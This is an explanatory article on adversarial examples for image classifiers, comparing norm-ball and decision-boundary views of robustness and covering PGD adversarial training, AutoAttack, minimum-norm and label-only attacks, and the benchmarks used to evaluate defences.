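# Adversarial examples at the decision boundary and inside norm balls: effects on robustness and generalisation

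## What are a norm ball and a decision boundary?

Adversarial examples are inputs altered slightly to make a machine-learning classifier mislabel them. The standard case is a photograph in which many pixel values change by amounts a viewer would hardly notice. *MMA Training* (Ding, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) shows a picture that a network labels "panda" before the change and "bucket" after it.

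Researchers describe a classifier's exposure to such changes in two ways, both based on the same geometry. They can fix a maximum size for the change and ask whether any change within that limit succeeds. The inputs within the limit form a *norm ball* around the original. Or they can measure how far the original lies from the *decision boundary*, where the classifier's answer changes. Most attacks, training methods and benchmarks use norm balls. A smaller body of work starts from the decision boundary and aims to improve robustness or reduce the loss of accuracy on ordinary inputs.

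### Scores and boundaries

A classifier is a function that takes a list of numbers and returns one score for each class. Its prediction is the class with the highest score. In CIFAR-10, the dataset used in most experiments in this field, each input is a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, which makes 3,072 numbers. There are ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks. Training adjusts the function's parameters to reduce a *loss*, a number that is large when the correct class has a low score relative to the others.

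One can picture each image as a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. The classifier cuts that space into regions, one or more for each answer, and the decision boundary is where the regions meet. Xu, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness*, make this exact. Write $z^c(x)$ for the score of class $c$ on input $x$, and $y$ for the correct class. The *logit margin* ("logit" is the usual word for a raw score) is

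$$\phi^y(x) = z^y(x) - \max_{y' \neq y} z^{y'}(x).$$

The margin for an input with correct class $y$ is the classifier's score for $y$ minus its highest score for any other class. It is positive when the classifier is right and negative when it is wrong. The decision boundary for class $y$ is the set of inputs where the margin is zero, meaning $y$ ties with another class for the top score. The trained network's boundary can differ from the true boundary, where people would change the label.

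### Norms and balls

A perturbation δ is a list of changes, one for each number in the input. A norm measures the size of δ as a single number. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes, the ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance (the square root of the sum of squares), and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change. For δ = (0.3, −0.4), these norms are 0.7, 0.5 and 0.4.

The norm ball of radius ε around $x$ contains every input within distance ε:

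$$B_\epsilon(x) = \{x' : \|x' - x\|_p \le \epsilon\}.$$

When each input consists of two numbers, the ℓ2 ball is a disc, the ℓ∞ ball is a square, and the ℓ1 ball is a square rotated by 45 degrees. An adversarial example is a point in the ball that the classifier gets wrong. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) also requires an adversarial example to be a valid image, with every pixel value between 0 and 1.

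The choice of norm matters more in high dimensions than the two-dimensional pictures suggest. An ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255 around a CIFAR-10 image contains points up to an ℓ2 distance of about 1.74 from the image, because all 3,072 values can change at once. The ℓ2 benchmark for the same images surveyed in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) has a radius of only 0.5. Neither norm matches human perception very well. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, defends them on the more modest ground that each specifies mathematically what the attacker may do.

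### The margin

The *margin* of an input is the size of the smallest perturbation that makes the classifier wrong:

$$d(x,y) = \min_{\delta} \|\delta\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \phi^y(x+\delta) \le 0.$$

Ding and colleagues call the δ that attains this minimum the "shortest successful perturbation". Scores change continuously as the input moves, so any path from a right answer to a wrong one passes through a point where two classes tie. The shortest successful perturbation of a correctly classified input therefore ends on the decision boundary, at the *nearest boundary point*. A misclassified input has margin zero.

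An input $x$ is robust at radius ε when the classifier is correct everywhere in the ball $B_\epsilon(x)$. This happens exactly when the margin, the length of the shortest perturbation that causes an error, exceeds ε. Every perturbation in the ball is then too short to cause an error. If the margin is ε or less, the shortest perturbation that causes an error lies in the ball, which includes its edge.

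The argument depends on the "≤" in the definition, which counts a tie as an error. If ties counted as correct, a ball could touch the boundary at a single point and still contain no errors, so an input with margin exactly ε would count as robust.

Robust accuracy at radius ε is therefore the share of test inputs whose margin is larger than ε. If every margin is known, robust accuracy can be calculated at all radii, and a plot of it against the radius is called the robustness curve. A test inside balls of a single radius gives one point on this curve.

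### A worked example

A classifier with two inputs, weights (3, 4) and no bias (constant term) computes the score $3x_1 + 4x_2$. It answers "positive" when the score is above zero and "negative" when it is below, so its decision boundary is the line $3x_1 + 4x_2 = 0$. The input (1, 1) has the correct label "positive" and a score of 7. Its Euclidean distance from the line is the score divided by the length of the weight vector, $7/\sqrt{3^2 + 4^2} = 1.4$.

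That depends on how fast a perturbation of a given size can pull the score down. Under ℓ∞, both coordinates can fall by the full amount $r$, and the score drops by 3$r$ + 4$r$ = 7$r$. Under ℓ1 the attacker does best to spend the whole budget on the coordinate with the larger weight, which lowers the score by 4$r$. Under ℓ2 the best direction runs straight along the weights, and the drop is 5$r$, since √(3² + 4²) = 5. These rates are themselves norms of the weight vector. Zhao gives the general rule for a linear classifier with weights $w$ and bias $b$:

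$$\text{distance in } \ell_p = \frac{|w \cdot x + b|}{\|w\|_q}, \qquad \frac{1}{p} + \frac{1}{q} = 1.$$

The norm ℓq is the *dual* of ℓp. The norms ℓ1 and ℓ∞ are duals of each other, and ℓ2 is its own dual.

| Norm of the perturbation | Dual norm of (3, 4) | Distance to the boundary | Nearest boundary point |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 4 | 7/4 = 1.75 | (1, −0.75) |
| ℓ2 | 5 | 7/5 = 1.4 | (0.16, −0.12) |
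| ℓ∞ | 7 | 7/7 = 1 | (0, 0) |

So with the same classifier, the same input is robust at radius 1.2 in ℓ1 and ℓ2 but not in ℓ∞. The nearest boundary point also changes with the norm.

The example also shows how the margin differs from the logit margin. Multiplying both weights by ten raises the score from 7 to 70 but does not move the line or change the three distances. A large gap between scores therefore does not prove that an input is far from the boundary.

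The ℓ∞ rate grows with the number of inputs. If a linear classifier put a weight of size 1 on each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, changing every value by 8/255, about 3% of its range, could shift the score by about 96. Zhao considers this accumulation of tiny changes the cleanest explanation of why adversarial examples are more than numerical accidents.

### Training inside the ball

*Adversarial training* exposes the network during training to perturbed inputs, chosen to be as hard as possible within the ball. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it the form that most later work adopts. With θ for the network's parameters and $L$ for the loss, the objective is

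$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \right].$$

The maximum inside the brackets is the attack, which looks for the perturbation with the highest loss. Training then adjusts θ to lower the average of these worst losses, which is the minimum outside the brackets.

For a neural network nobody can solve the inner problem exactly. Mądry and colleagues approximate it with *projected gradient descent* (PGD). In the ℓ∞ case it works like this:

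1. Start from the original input, or from a random point in its ball.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which gives for each pixel value the direction that raises the loss.
3. Move every pixel value by a fixed step α in that direction.
4. If a value now differs from the original by more than ε, set it back to the limit. This is the projection onto the ball.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.

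As a formula, with Π for the projection, each round is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{B_\epsilon(x)}\big(x^t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big).$$

In their CIFAR-10 experiment, Mądry and colleagues allowed each pixel value to change by up to 8 levels out of 255 and trained the network on attacks made of seven steps of 2 levels each. Its accuracy on unperturbed test images was 87.3%, compared with 95.2% for the same architecture after ordinary training. Under attack, the adversarially trained network's accuracy was 56.1% against a single full-size step, 50.0% against seven PGD steps and 45.8% against twenty. Accuracy under attack therefore has to be read alongside the strength of the attack used to measure it.

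To test whether PGD came close to the maximum loss in the ball, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points in the ball for each of several images. The end points lay far apart, but their losses clustered tightly with no outliers. They took this as evidence that other gradient-based attacks would do little better. Their conclusion held up fairly well for their own network but much less well for some later defences, as the tests below show.

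PGD does not stop when it crosses the boundary, because the loss usually keeps rising on the far side. In the worked example, suppose the ℓ∞ radius is 2, the step size is 0.75, and PGD starts at (1, 1). The first step reaches (0.25, 0.25), where the score is 1.75. The second reaches (−0.5, −0.5), where the score is −3.5 and the answer is wrong. The third would land outside the ball at (−1.25, −1.25), so the projection moves it back to (−1, −1), where the score is −7. A single step of size 2 ends at the same point. This point is as deep in the wrong region as the input was in the right one, and it is twice as far from the input as the nearest boundary point, (0, 0).

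With a radius of 0.5, however, PGD stops at the edge of the ball, at (0.5, 0.5) with a score of 3.5, and does not reach the decision boundary.

The norm-ball and decision-boundary views agree about which inputs are robust, but they lead to training on different points. With a fixed radius, the training points lie beyond the boundary when the margin is small and short of it when the margin is large. A boundary method uses the nearest boundary point, whatever its distance. In testing, an attack inside the ball checks whether a perturbation succeeds within one radius, whereas a minimum-norm attack estimates the margin by searching for the smallest successful perturbation.

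### Three things called boundary examples

Papers use "boundary example" and its variants for at least three different objects. Separate names are useful because a claim that training on boundary examples helps can mean quite different things depending on the object.

A *nearest boundary point* is the point on the boundary closest to a given input. For a neural network, there is no formula for it. Xu and colleagues find it with an attack called FAB, which replaces the curved boundary with a flat approximation, projects onto that much as in the linear example, and repeats, while pulling the point back towards the original input. The result is generally only locally closest, so a nearer point may exist in some other direction. Ding and colleagues use an approximation that takes less computation. They run PGD once, then search along the straight line between the input and the result until they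 reach the boundary.

A *first-crossing example* is the first misclassified point that an iterative attack reaches as it moves outward. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*, produce such points by stopping PGD early to avoid the overshoot described above. A setting τ limits how many more steps the attack may take after the first error, with τ = 0 allowing none. In a two-class illustration, they show that the last steps of a ten-step PGD run move the perturbed points in among the other class's ordinary examples, which makes it hard to fit both at once. Hameed and Buesser (2022), in *Boundary Adversarial Examples Against Adversarial Overfitting*, also collect first-crossing examples and call them boundary adversarial examples.

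In the worked example, the first step to cross the boundary lands at (−0.5, −0.5), well past the nearest boundary point at (0, 0). Smaller steps would reduce this overshoot, but if the boundary is curved, the path might still cross it somewhere other than the nearest point.

A *near-boundary sample* is an unperturbed data point that the classifier gets right by a small margin. *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020) estimates how close a point is to the boundary by counting the PGD steps needed to fool the current network. The method still trains on perturbed versions of the images, but it uses each original's step count to weight the loss. As *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2021) explains, points close to the boundary get large weights and distant ones get small weights. Xu and colleagues object to using the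 step count because it is a rough proxy for the margin. They also object to using the logit margin, because a larger logit margin need not mean a larger distance from the boundary.

### Measuring accuracy under attack

Two percentages summarise most experiments. *Clean accuracy* is the share of unperturbed test inputs that the classifier gets right. *Robust accuracy* is the share that it still gets right under attack, at a stated norm and radius. A successful attack proves that the margin is at most ε, but a failed attack may only mean that the attacker searched badly, so measured robust accuracy is in practice an upper bound on the true value. A *certificate* is a mathematical proof that no perturbation in the ball succeeds. It gives a lower bound on the margin, often smaller than the true margin.

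Croce and Hein found that bad searching is common. They blamed two features of standard PGD, its fixed step size and its usual loss, the cross-entropy. When a network's scores are very large, the computed gradient of the cross-entropy rounds to zero and PGD has no direction to follow. They showed this on one published CIFAR-10 defence by dividing all its scores by a constant, which changes neither its answers nor its margins. With the original scores, almost every entry of the gradient was zero and PGD barely worked. After the rescaling, the same attack gave a much more accurate measure of robustness.

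Their remedy was *AutoAttack*, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning for each new defence. An input counts as robust only if it withstands all four:

- APGD on the cross-entropy. APGD is a version of PGD that starts with a large step and halves it when progress stalls.
- APGD on a ratio of score differences, which rescaling cannot distort, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn.
- FAB, the search for a nearby boundary point, again aimed at nine wrong classes.
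- Square Attack, which queries the classifier up to 5,000 times and uses no gradients.

So the standard norm-ball test already includes a boundary method, FAB. The amount FAB adds at a fixed radius varies. On the networks in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026), FAB and Square Attack found nothing that the two APGD attacks had missed.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported in all but two cases, and lower by more than 10 percentage points for 13 models. They proposed it as a minimum test for any new defence, since attacks built against a particular model can be stronger. RobustBench, the public leaderboard that grew out of this work, accepts such attacks and lists the lowest robust accuracy found for each model. One entry, MeanSparse, scored 75.28%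 under AutoAttack and 73.10% under a stronger attack.

The leaderboard's most common setting is CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞ perturbations of radius 8/255. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so each may change by at most 8, the same limit that Mądry and colleagues chose. In this setting, RobustBench lists an ordinarily trained network at 94.78% clean and 0.0% robust accuracy. The entry for Mądry and colleagues has 87.14% clean and 44.04% robust accuracy. The top entry, a much larger network trained on an additional 300 million synthetic images, has 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy. The 98 robust models that Bunzel took from the leaderboard, published between 2018 and 2024, average 87.49% clean and 53.44% robust accuracy.

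The radius is a convention, and researchers have criticised it for different reasons. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that AutoAttack at 8/255 alters images so strongly that even simple detectors catch nearly all of them, so it poorly represents a realistic attacker. Ding and colleagues object that researchers choose ε by assuming that changes inside the ball are imperceptible, which is not consistently true, and that one radius cannot suit every image in a dataset. The convention remains in use despite these criticisms. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, from November 2026, trains at 8/255 and reports AutoAttack results on the full CIFAR-10 test set.

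## What can a test inside one norm ball miss?

A perfect search of a norm ball finds every crossing of the decision boundary inside it. The resulting robust accuracy is exact for that radius and norm, provided the original label stays correct throughout the ball. The next section examines this assumption.

A search inside one norm ball gives no information about what happens just outside the radius, and very little about other norms. Real attacks are imperfect searches, so they also miss some decision boundary crossings inside the ball.

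### Just outside the radius

Two classifiers can have the same robust accuracy at 8/255 but very different margins. One might fail on all its remaining images at 9/255 and the other only at 16/255. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, compare two classifiers that both separate a toy dataset perfectly. The first has a smooth boundary that passes close to half of the points and far from the rest. The second has a wiggly boundary at a middling distance from every point. At some radius $r$, the smooth one has 50% robust accuracy and the wiggly one 100%. At $2r$, the smooth one still has 50% and the wiggly one has 0%. They also prove that, for any two disjoint sets of radii, one can construct data and two classifiers so that one classifier has the higher robust accuracy at every radius in the first set and the other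 at every radius in the second.

The same thing happened with real networks. Risse and colleagues measured five small CIFAR-10 networks under ℓ∞ attacks. Their results, converted here from error to robust accuracy, were:

| Training method | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 40% | 1% | 0% |
| Adversarial training | 62% | 32% | 8% |
| Robust loss (KW) | 57% | 43% | 27% |
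| Margin regularisation with adversarial training | 58% | 37% | 16% |
| Margin regularisation for several norms | 46% | 26% | 9% |

KW minimises a provable upper bound on the worst loss in the ball, and margin regularisation adds a penalty when the boundary comes too close to the training data. Among the four robust methods, adversarial training comes first at a radius of 1/255 and last at 8/255. The networks had only two convolutional layers and PGD was the only attack, so the percentages themselves are of historical interest, but the reversal is large, with adversarial training going from 5 points ahead of KW to 19 points behind.

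Risse and colleagues also found that some of the curves for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, two datasets of small greyscale images, bent at about the radius used in training. They read this as a possible sign of overfitting to that radius. Training may push the boundary only just past the radius used in the test. The model would then do well in a test at that radius, and only a curve would reveal the problem. Risse and colleagues counted 22 robustness papers at three recent conferences, 12 of which gave results for a single radius.

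### Under other norms

A perturbation's ℓ∞ norm (its largest absolute change to any coordinate) is at most its ℓ2 norm (its Euclidean length), which is at most its ℓ1 norm (the sum of its absolute changes). The ℓ∞ ball of radius ε therefore contains the ℓ2 and ℓ1 balls of the same radius. Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019) point out in *Adversarial Robustness Curves* that a classifier that is robust in ℓ∞ at some radius must also be robust in the other two norms at that radius.

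At the radii commonly used for CIFAR-10, robustness in an ℓ∞ ball guarantees little robustness in an ℓ2 ball, and vice versa. Robustness within the ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 guarantees ℓ2 robustness only up to the same radius, and the usual ℓ2 radius, 0.5, is about sixteen times that. Robustness within the ℓ2 radius of 0.5 guarantees ℓ∞ robustness only up to 0.5/√3072, or about 2.3/255.

For a linear classifier, distances in different norms are proportional, as in the worked example of the previous section, so changing the norm only stretches the robustness curve. With a curved boundary, changing the norm can also change the curve's shape. Göpfert and colleagues placed points at an ℓ2 distance of exactly 1 from a parabola. Robust accuracy falls from 100% to 0% at radius 1 in ℓ2, but it falls in steps in ℓ1 and ℓ∞ because those distances vary from point to point. Readers who rely on linear examples,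 which are common in the theory of this field, can therefore underestimate how much the norm matters.

### Crossings the attack did not find

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, show how much a weak search can miss inside a fixed ball. They trained a linear classifier on top of each of 42 pretrained image encoders, from standard families such as ResNet, ViT and CLIP, and attacked 994 images within an ℓ2 radius of 0.25. After 10 steps of PGD, ViT-B/16 still correctly classified 60.1% of the images it had classified correctly before the attack. After 200 steps in the same ball, that figure was 8.4%. Going from 10 to 200 steps lowered the figure by at least 20 percentage points for 17 of the 42 encoders, but by only 2.0 for DINO ViT-S/16. People stop early because longer attacks take more compute. The 10-step runs took 2.15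 GPU-hours and the 200-step runs took 41.03.

The 10-step score had almost no rank correlation with the later loss (−0.006). Huang and colleagues found a better predictor in the same data, a measure they call drift. It is the extra reduction in the correct class's lead from ten steps of PGD compared with a single gradient step, divided by the reduction that a linear approximation predicts. If the extra steps gain a lot, the class scores are probably curved near the image and the search is probably unfinished. Median drift had a rank correlation of 0.811 with the later loss. If there were only enough computing time to retest 11 encoders, choosing those with the most drift would have picked 11 of the 17 fragile ones, compared with 5 when choosing by the 10-step score.

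Adversarially trained networks may lose less accuracy than others when an attack takes more steps. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, for instance, lost only about four percentage points of accuracy when the attack went from seven steps to twenty.

### Searching for the nearest crossing

A minimum-norm attack finds a perturbation whose length is an upper bound on the margin, so one such length per test image is enough to estimate a robustness curve.

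DeepFool, which Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, introduced, is among the simplest. It treats the network as if it were linear around the current point $x_i$, with the gradient in place of the weights. With $f(x)$ for the score of a two-class classifier, it takes the step

$$r_i = -\frac{f(x_i)}{\|\nabla f(x_i)\|_2^2}\,\nabla f(x_i).$$

DeepFool then recomputes the gradient at the new point and repeats the step until the predicted class changes. Since the steps often end almost exactly on the boundary, the attack multiplies the total perturbation by 1.02 to push the point across. With more than two classes, it makes this calculation for the boundary with each other class and steps toward the closest one. For other norms, it uses the dual norm of the gradient, as in the linear rule.

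DeepFool can miss the nearest boundary point when a classifier's score is nonlinear. Suppose a classifier computes $x_1x_2$ and answers "positive" when the product is above zero. The boundary consists of the two axes, so the nearest boundary point to (2, 1) is (2, 0), at a distance of 1. At (2, 1) the score is 2 and the gradient is (1, 2). DeepFool's first step is −(2/5)(1, 2) = (−0.4, −0.8), which leads to (1.6, 0.2). The second leads to about (1.575, 0.003), and the attack settles at about (1.575, 0), before the final 2% push. That point is 1.086 from the start, almost 9% farther than the nearest boundary point. Each step takes the shortest route to the estimated boundary from the current point, without accounting for the distance from the original input. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledge that their method is greedy and is not guaranteed to find the minimum.

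The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB), the boundary method inside AutoAttack, adds that pull. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, also start from a flat approximation π of the boundary at the current point. They project both the current point and the original input onto it, and move to a weighted average of the two projections:

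$$x_{i+1} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{proj}_\pi(x_i) + \alpha\,\mathrm{proj}_\pi(x_{\text{orig}}), \qquad \alpha = \min\left(\frac{d_i}{d_i + d_{\text{orig}}},\ \alpha_{\max}\right).$$

Here $d_i$ and $d_{\text{orig}}$ are the distances of the two points from π. When the current point is close to the boundary, α is small and the attack stays near it, because the approximation is most accurate there. The projections keep every pixel value within its permitted range, whereas DeepFool projects first and clips the values afterwards.

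FAB also overshoots π slightly to cross the boundary sooner. Whenever it crosses, it keeps the new point if that is the closest so far to the original input, then moves a tenth of the way back towards that input and continues from there. Finally, it refines the best point with a short search along the line to the original input.

In the example, the first round is the same as DeepFool's because it starts from the original point. With $\alpha_{\max}$ = 0.1 and no overshoot, the second round lands just across the boundary at about (1.605, −0.001), a distance of 1.076 from the original. The third round reduces the distance to 1.056, and later rounds move the point along the axis towards (2, 0).

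FAB depends on ratios of scores to gradients, so very large scores do not stall it as they can stall PGD.

### How good are the searches?

In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) compared 20 gradient-based attacks in 102 implementations on nine CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models. Each attack could use at most 2,000 forward and backward passes through the network per image. To include attacks designed for a fixed radius, they searched for the smallest radius at which each one succeeded. For each image, they took the shortest perturbation that any attack had found, and they used the resulting curve as the best available estimate.

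An attack's *optimality* depends on how closely its own curve approaches that one. If $A$ is the area under a robustness curve, $\rho(0)$ the clean accuracy and $\varepsilon_0$ the radius at which the best curve reaches zero, then

$$\text{optimality} = \frac{\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_0 - A_{\text{attack}}}{\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_0 - A_{\text{best}}}.$$

A score of 100% means the attack matched the shortest known perturbation on every image. On CIFAR-10, the better of two DeepFool implementations scored 40.6% in ℓ2. DDN, a minimum-norm attack, and APGD, the fixed-radius attack used in AutoAttack, tied for the lead in ℓ2 at 92.9%. In ℓ∞, two versions of APGD led with 97.6% and 97.5%. FAB was not in the top five in any norm. So minimum-norm attacks are not necessarily better at finding the boundary, and a good fixed-radius attack run at several radii does about as well.

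In some cases, the software mattered as much as the attack method. APGD scored 90.9% in ℓ1 with its original code but about 26% with the version in ART, a popular library. ART's default of five random starts used up the passes before the attack could try smaller radii. A user who trusted that version would have overestimated the network's robustness.

### Measuring the whole curve

No single attack reached 100%, which suggests combining them. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) combines seven minimum-norm attacks, including a version of APGD that adjusts its radius as it runs, and adds random restarts and runs aimed at particular wrong classes. It keeps the shortest successful perturbation for each image and calls the resulting curve the *attack frontier*. The true robustness curve must lie on or below this frontier.

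Running the whole pool on every new model would take too much computation, so Scionis and colleagues build smaller ensembles limited to 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 queries per image, where a query is one forward or backward pass. A greedy procedure starts with no attacks and repeatedly adds queries where they raise average optimality most per query. They chose the ensembles using 17 robust models and tested them on 13 held-out defences, eight for CIFAR-10 and five for ImageNet, with 1,000 images for each.

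AutoAttack gives robust accuracy at one radius per run. The comparison of whole curves of robust accuracy against radius therefore used AutoAttack runs at ten radii on each model, with the points joined by straight lines. A second comparison used only the reference radius, which for CIFAR-10 is 12 in ℓ1, 0.5 in ℓ2 and 8/255 in ℓ∞. The table gives the number of held-out defences, out of 13, on which the ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack.

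| Norm | Whole curve: 4,000 / 8,000 / 12,000 queries | Reference radius: 4,000 / 8,000 / 12,000 queries | Mean robust accuracy at the reference radius, 12,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 8 / 12 / 13 | 2 / 7 / 10 | 0.6 points below AutoAttack's |
| ℓ2 | 12 / 12 / 12 | 13 / 13 / 13 | 1.5 points below |
| ℓ∞ | 9 / 10 / 10 | 4 / 5 / 5 | 0.2 points above |

Lower robust accuracy means a stronger attack. The gain over AutoAttack is clearest in ℓ2, where one ImageNet model's robust accuracy fell from 20.3% to 15.5%. In ℓ∞, the setting of most published results, AutoAttack was slightly stronger at the reference radius and used at most 6,691 queries per image. Its standard ℓ∞ scores therefore look close to what a much larger search would find.

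However, the ensemble's queries cover every radius at once, whereas AutoAttack has to be run again for each one. The differences over whole curves are small, often a few tenths of a percentage point of optimality in ℓ∞. Some of that difference may come from the straight lines drawn between points, which overstate robust accuracy wherever the true curve falls below them.

More queries can only lower an estimated curve, and Scionis and colleagues use this to save computation. If a new defence's curve at 4,000 queries already lies below an established defence's curve at 12,000, the new defence is less robust at every radius by this measure, and the remaining 8,000 queries are unnecessary.

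### Do rankings change with the radius?

The robustness ranking of defences changes with the radius of the norm ball, by a lot in ℓ2. When Scionis and colleagues recomputed AutoAttack's ranking at ten radii, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places in ℓ2. In ℓ∞ on ImageNet, all ten models moved by at least two places.

Ranks exaggerate small differences, though. At the ℓ2 reference radius, seven of the CIFAR-10 models have robust accuracies between 62.2% and 66.7%, so a model can rise several ranks by gaining a few percentage points.

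One pair of networks is stronger evidence than the others that rankings can change with the radius. At an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, a network trained against ℓ∞ perturbations has 70.3% robust accuracy, compared with 58.9% for a network trained against ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ perturbations together. At larger radii, the second network has the higher robust accuracy. In ℓ∞, only one pair changed order beyond the reference radius, on ImageNet. The evidence that testing at one fixed radius misleads is therefore much stronger for ℓ2 than for ℓ∞, the setting most papers use.

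To rank defences without choosing a radius, they propose the *Defense Optimality Index*. For each image, they take the largest margin any defence achieves, as measured by the attack ensemble. These margins form a *defence frontier*, the curve of an imaginary model that is as robust on each image as the best defence for that image. A defence's index is the area under its own curve divided by the area under this frontier. In ℓ2, the two networks above score almost the same, with 60.4% for the one trained against several norms and 59.5% for the other.

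The index also shows that robustness transfers poorly between norms. One CIFAR-10 network trained against ℓ∞ perturbations ranks first of 20 in ℓ∞, 16th in ℓ2, 14th in ℓ1 and 13th in ℓ0, which counts how many values change. Its robust accuracy is 66.7% at the ℓ∞ reference radius and 7.8% at the ℓ1 reference radius. A network trained against ℓ0 perturbations ranks first in ℓ0 and 18th in ℓ∞. However, three ImageNet models rank in the top four in every norm.

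Scionis and colleagues name three limitations. Both frontiers depend on which attacks and defences are in the pool. Building the ensembles requires long preliminary runs, which the query budgets don't count. Every attack in the pool uses gradients, so a defence that hides or distorts its gradients may look more robust than it is. The index has other weaknesses. It is an area, so it doesn't show where along the curve a defence is strong, and it gives weight to large radii, at which a person might no longer agree with some of the original labels.

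### Attacks that see only the label

Hiding a classifier's gradients does not stop *label-only* attacks, also called decision-based attacks, which use only the class it predicts for each input. They start with an input that the classifier gets wrong and move it closer to the original input while keeping it misclassified.

The Boundary Attack, from 2018, takes random steps along the boundary and keeps those that reduce the distance to the original input. It works, but *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) notes that it needs many queries. HopSkipJump, from 2020, applies many small random shifts to a point on the boundary and observes which of them change the label. *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* (2026) explains that these samples give an estimate of the boundary's normal, the direction perpendicular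 to it. The attack steps in that direction and then uses a binary search to return to the boundary at a point nearer the original.

Such attacks work best when the boundary is nearly flat, and adversarial training tends to flatten it. *Adversarial Training May Be a Double-Edged Sword* (Rahmati, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Dai, 2021) examines whether this flattening helps the attacker by comparing an ordinary ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one on ImageNet images. The paper defines *robustness gain* as the ℓ2 size of the perturbation needed to fool the adversarially trained network divided by the size needed to fool the ordinary one.

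Under DeepFool, the perturbation sizes were 3.618 for the robust network and 0.209 for the ordinary one, a gain of about 17 times. Under three label-only attacks, tested on 300 images, the gain was lower, and it rose as the attacks made more queries. The robust network still required larger perturbations than the ordinary one under every attack.

Rahmati and colleagues attribute the lower gain to the flatter boundary, whose normal is easier to estimate from a limited number of queries. Their best evidence is a comparison of two label-only attacks. GeoDA, which assumes a nearly flat boundary, did about as well as HopSkipJump on the ordinary network and much better on the robust one. DeepFool also converged faster on the robust network, taking a median of two steps compared with four on the ordinary one.

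However, part of the effect may arise only because the gain is a ratio. With few queries, an attack overestimates the distance on both networks, and the same error inflates the ordinary network's distance by a much larger proportion because its true distance is so small. If an attack overshot both distances by 1, the gain would fall from 17 to about 3.8 even if the two networks did not differ in flatness. This would also explain why the gain rises with more queries. The comparison with GeoDA does not have this problem, but it uses only one pair of networks.

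### A defence that checked only a small ball

Some defences examine a ball around the input they receive, which may already be adversarial. In *region classification*, which Cao and Gong proposed in 2017, the classifier labels many random points in a small hypercube around the input and returns the majority label. The idea is that ordinary adversarial examples lie just across the boundary, so most of the points around them still get the correct label.

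In *Decision Boundary Analysis of Adversarial Examples*, He, Li and Song (2018) built an attack called OPTMARGIN to defeat region classification, a defence that labels an input by majority vote over nearby points. The attack searches for one small perturbation that makes the classifier mislabel both the perturbed input and 19 shifted copies of it. The resulting example lies far enough inside the wrong region that most nearby points are misclassified too.

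On 100 CIFAR-10 images, region classification correctly labelled 71% of ordinary low-confidence adversarial examples but 5% of OPTMARGIN examples. On MNIST the figures were 95% and 1%. With adversarially trained networks, accuracy on OPTMARGIN examples was 5% on CIFAR-10 and 10% on MNIST. OPTMARGIN perturbations were about 37% larger than the low-confidence ones on the ordinary CIFAR-10 network and only 7% larger on the adversarially trained one.

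He et al. then searched farther from each CIFAR-10 input, moving in 1,000 random directions until the predicted class changed, and recorded the distance and the new class. Low-confidence adversarial examples were very close to a boundary in most directions, usually with the original class on the other side. OPTMARGIN examples were farther from the boundary, but still closer than unperturbed images.

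On MNIST, a small neural network trained on these measurements correctly classified at least 90.4% of OPTMARGIN examples and at least 90.4% of unperturbed images. It generalised badly to attacks missing from its training data. When He and colleagues trained it only on low-confidence examples, it missed 74.1% of OPTMARGIN examples on the ordinary MNIST network. The measurements could also take about 70 seconds per image. He and colleagues left open whether an attacker who knew about the detector could make an adversarial example whose surroundings resemble those of an unperturbed image.

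### The case for a fixed radius

A fixed norm and radius form part of a *threat model*, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and may do. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) argues that without a threat model, no experiment can refute the claim that a defence works. If the claim is robustness to ℓ2 perturbations up to size 1.5, one successful perturbation of ℓ2 size 1.4 refutes it for that input. A successful attack with a small ℓ∞ perturbation whose ℓ2 size exceeds 1.5 would be useful to know about, but it would not refute the claim.

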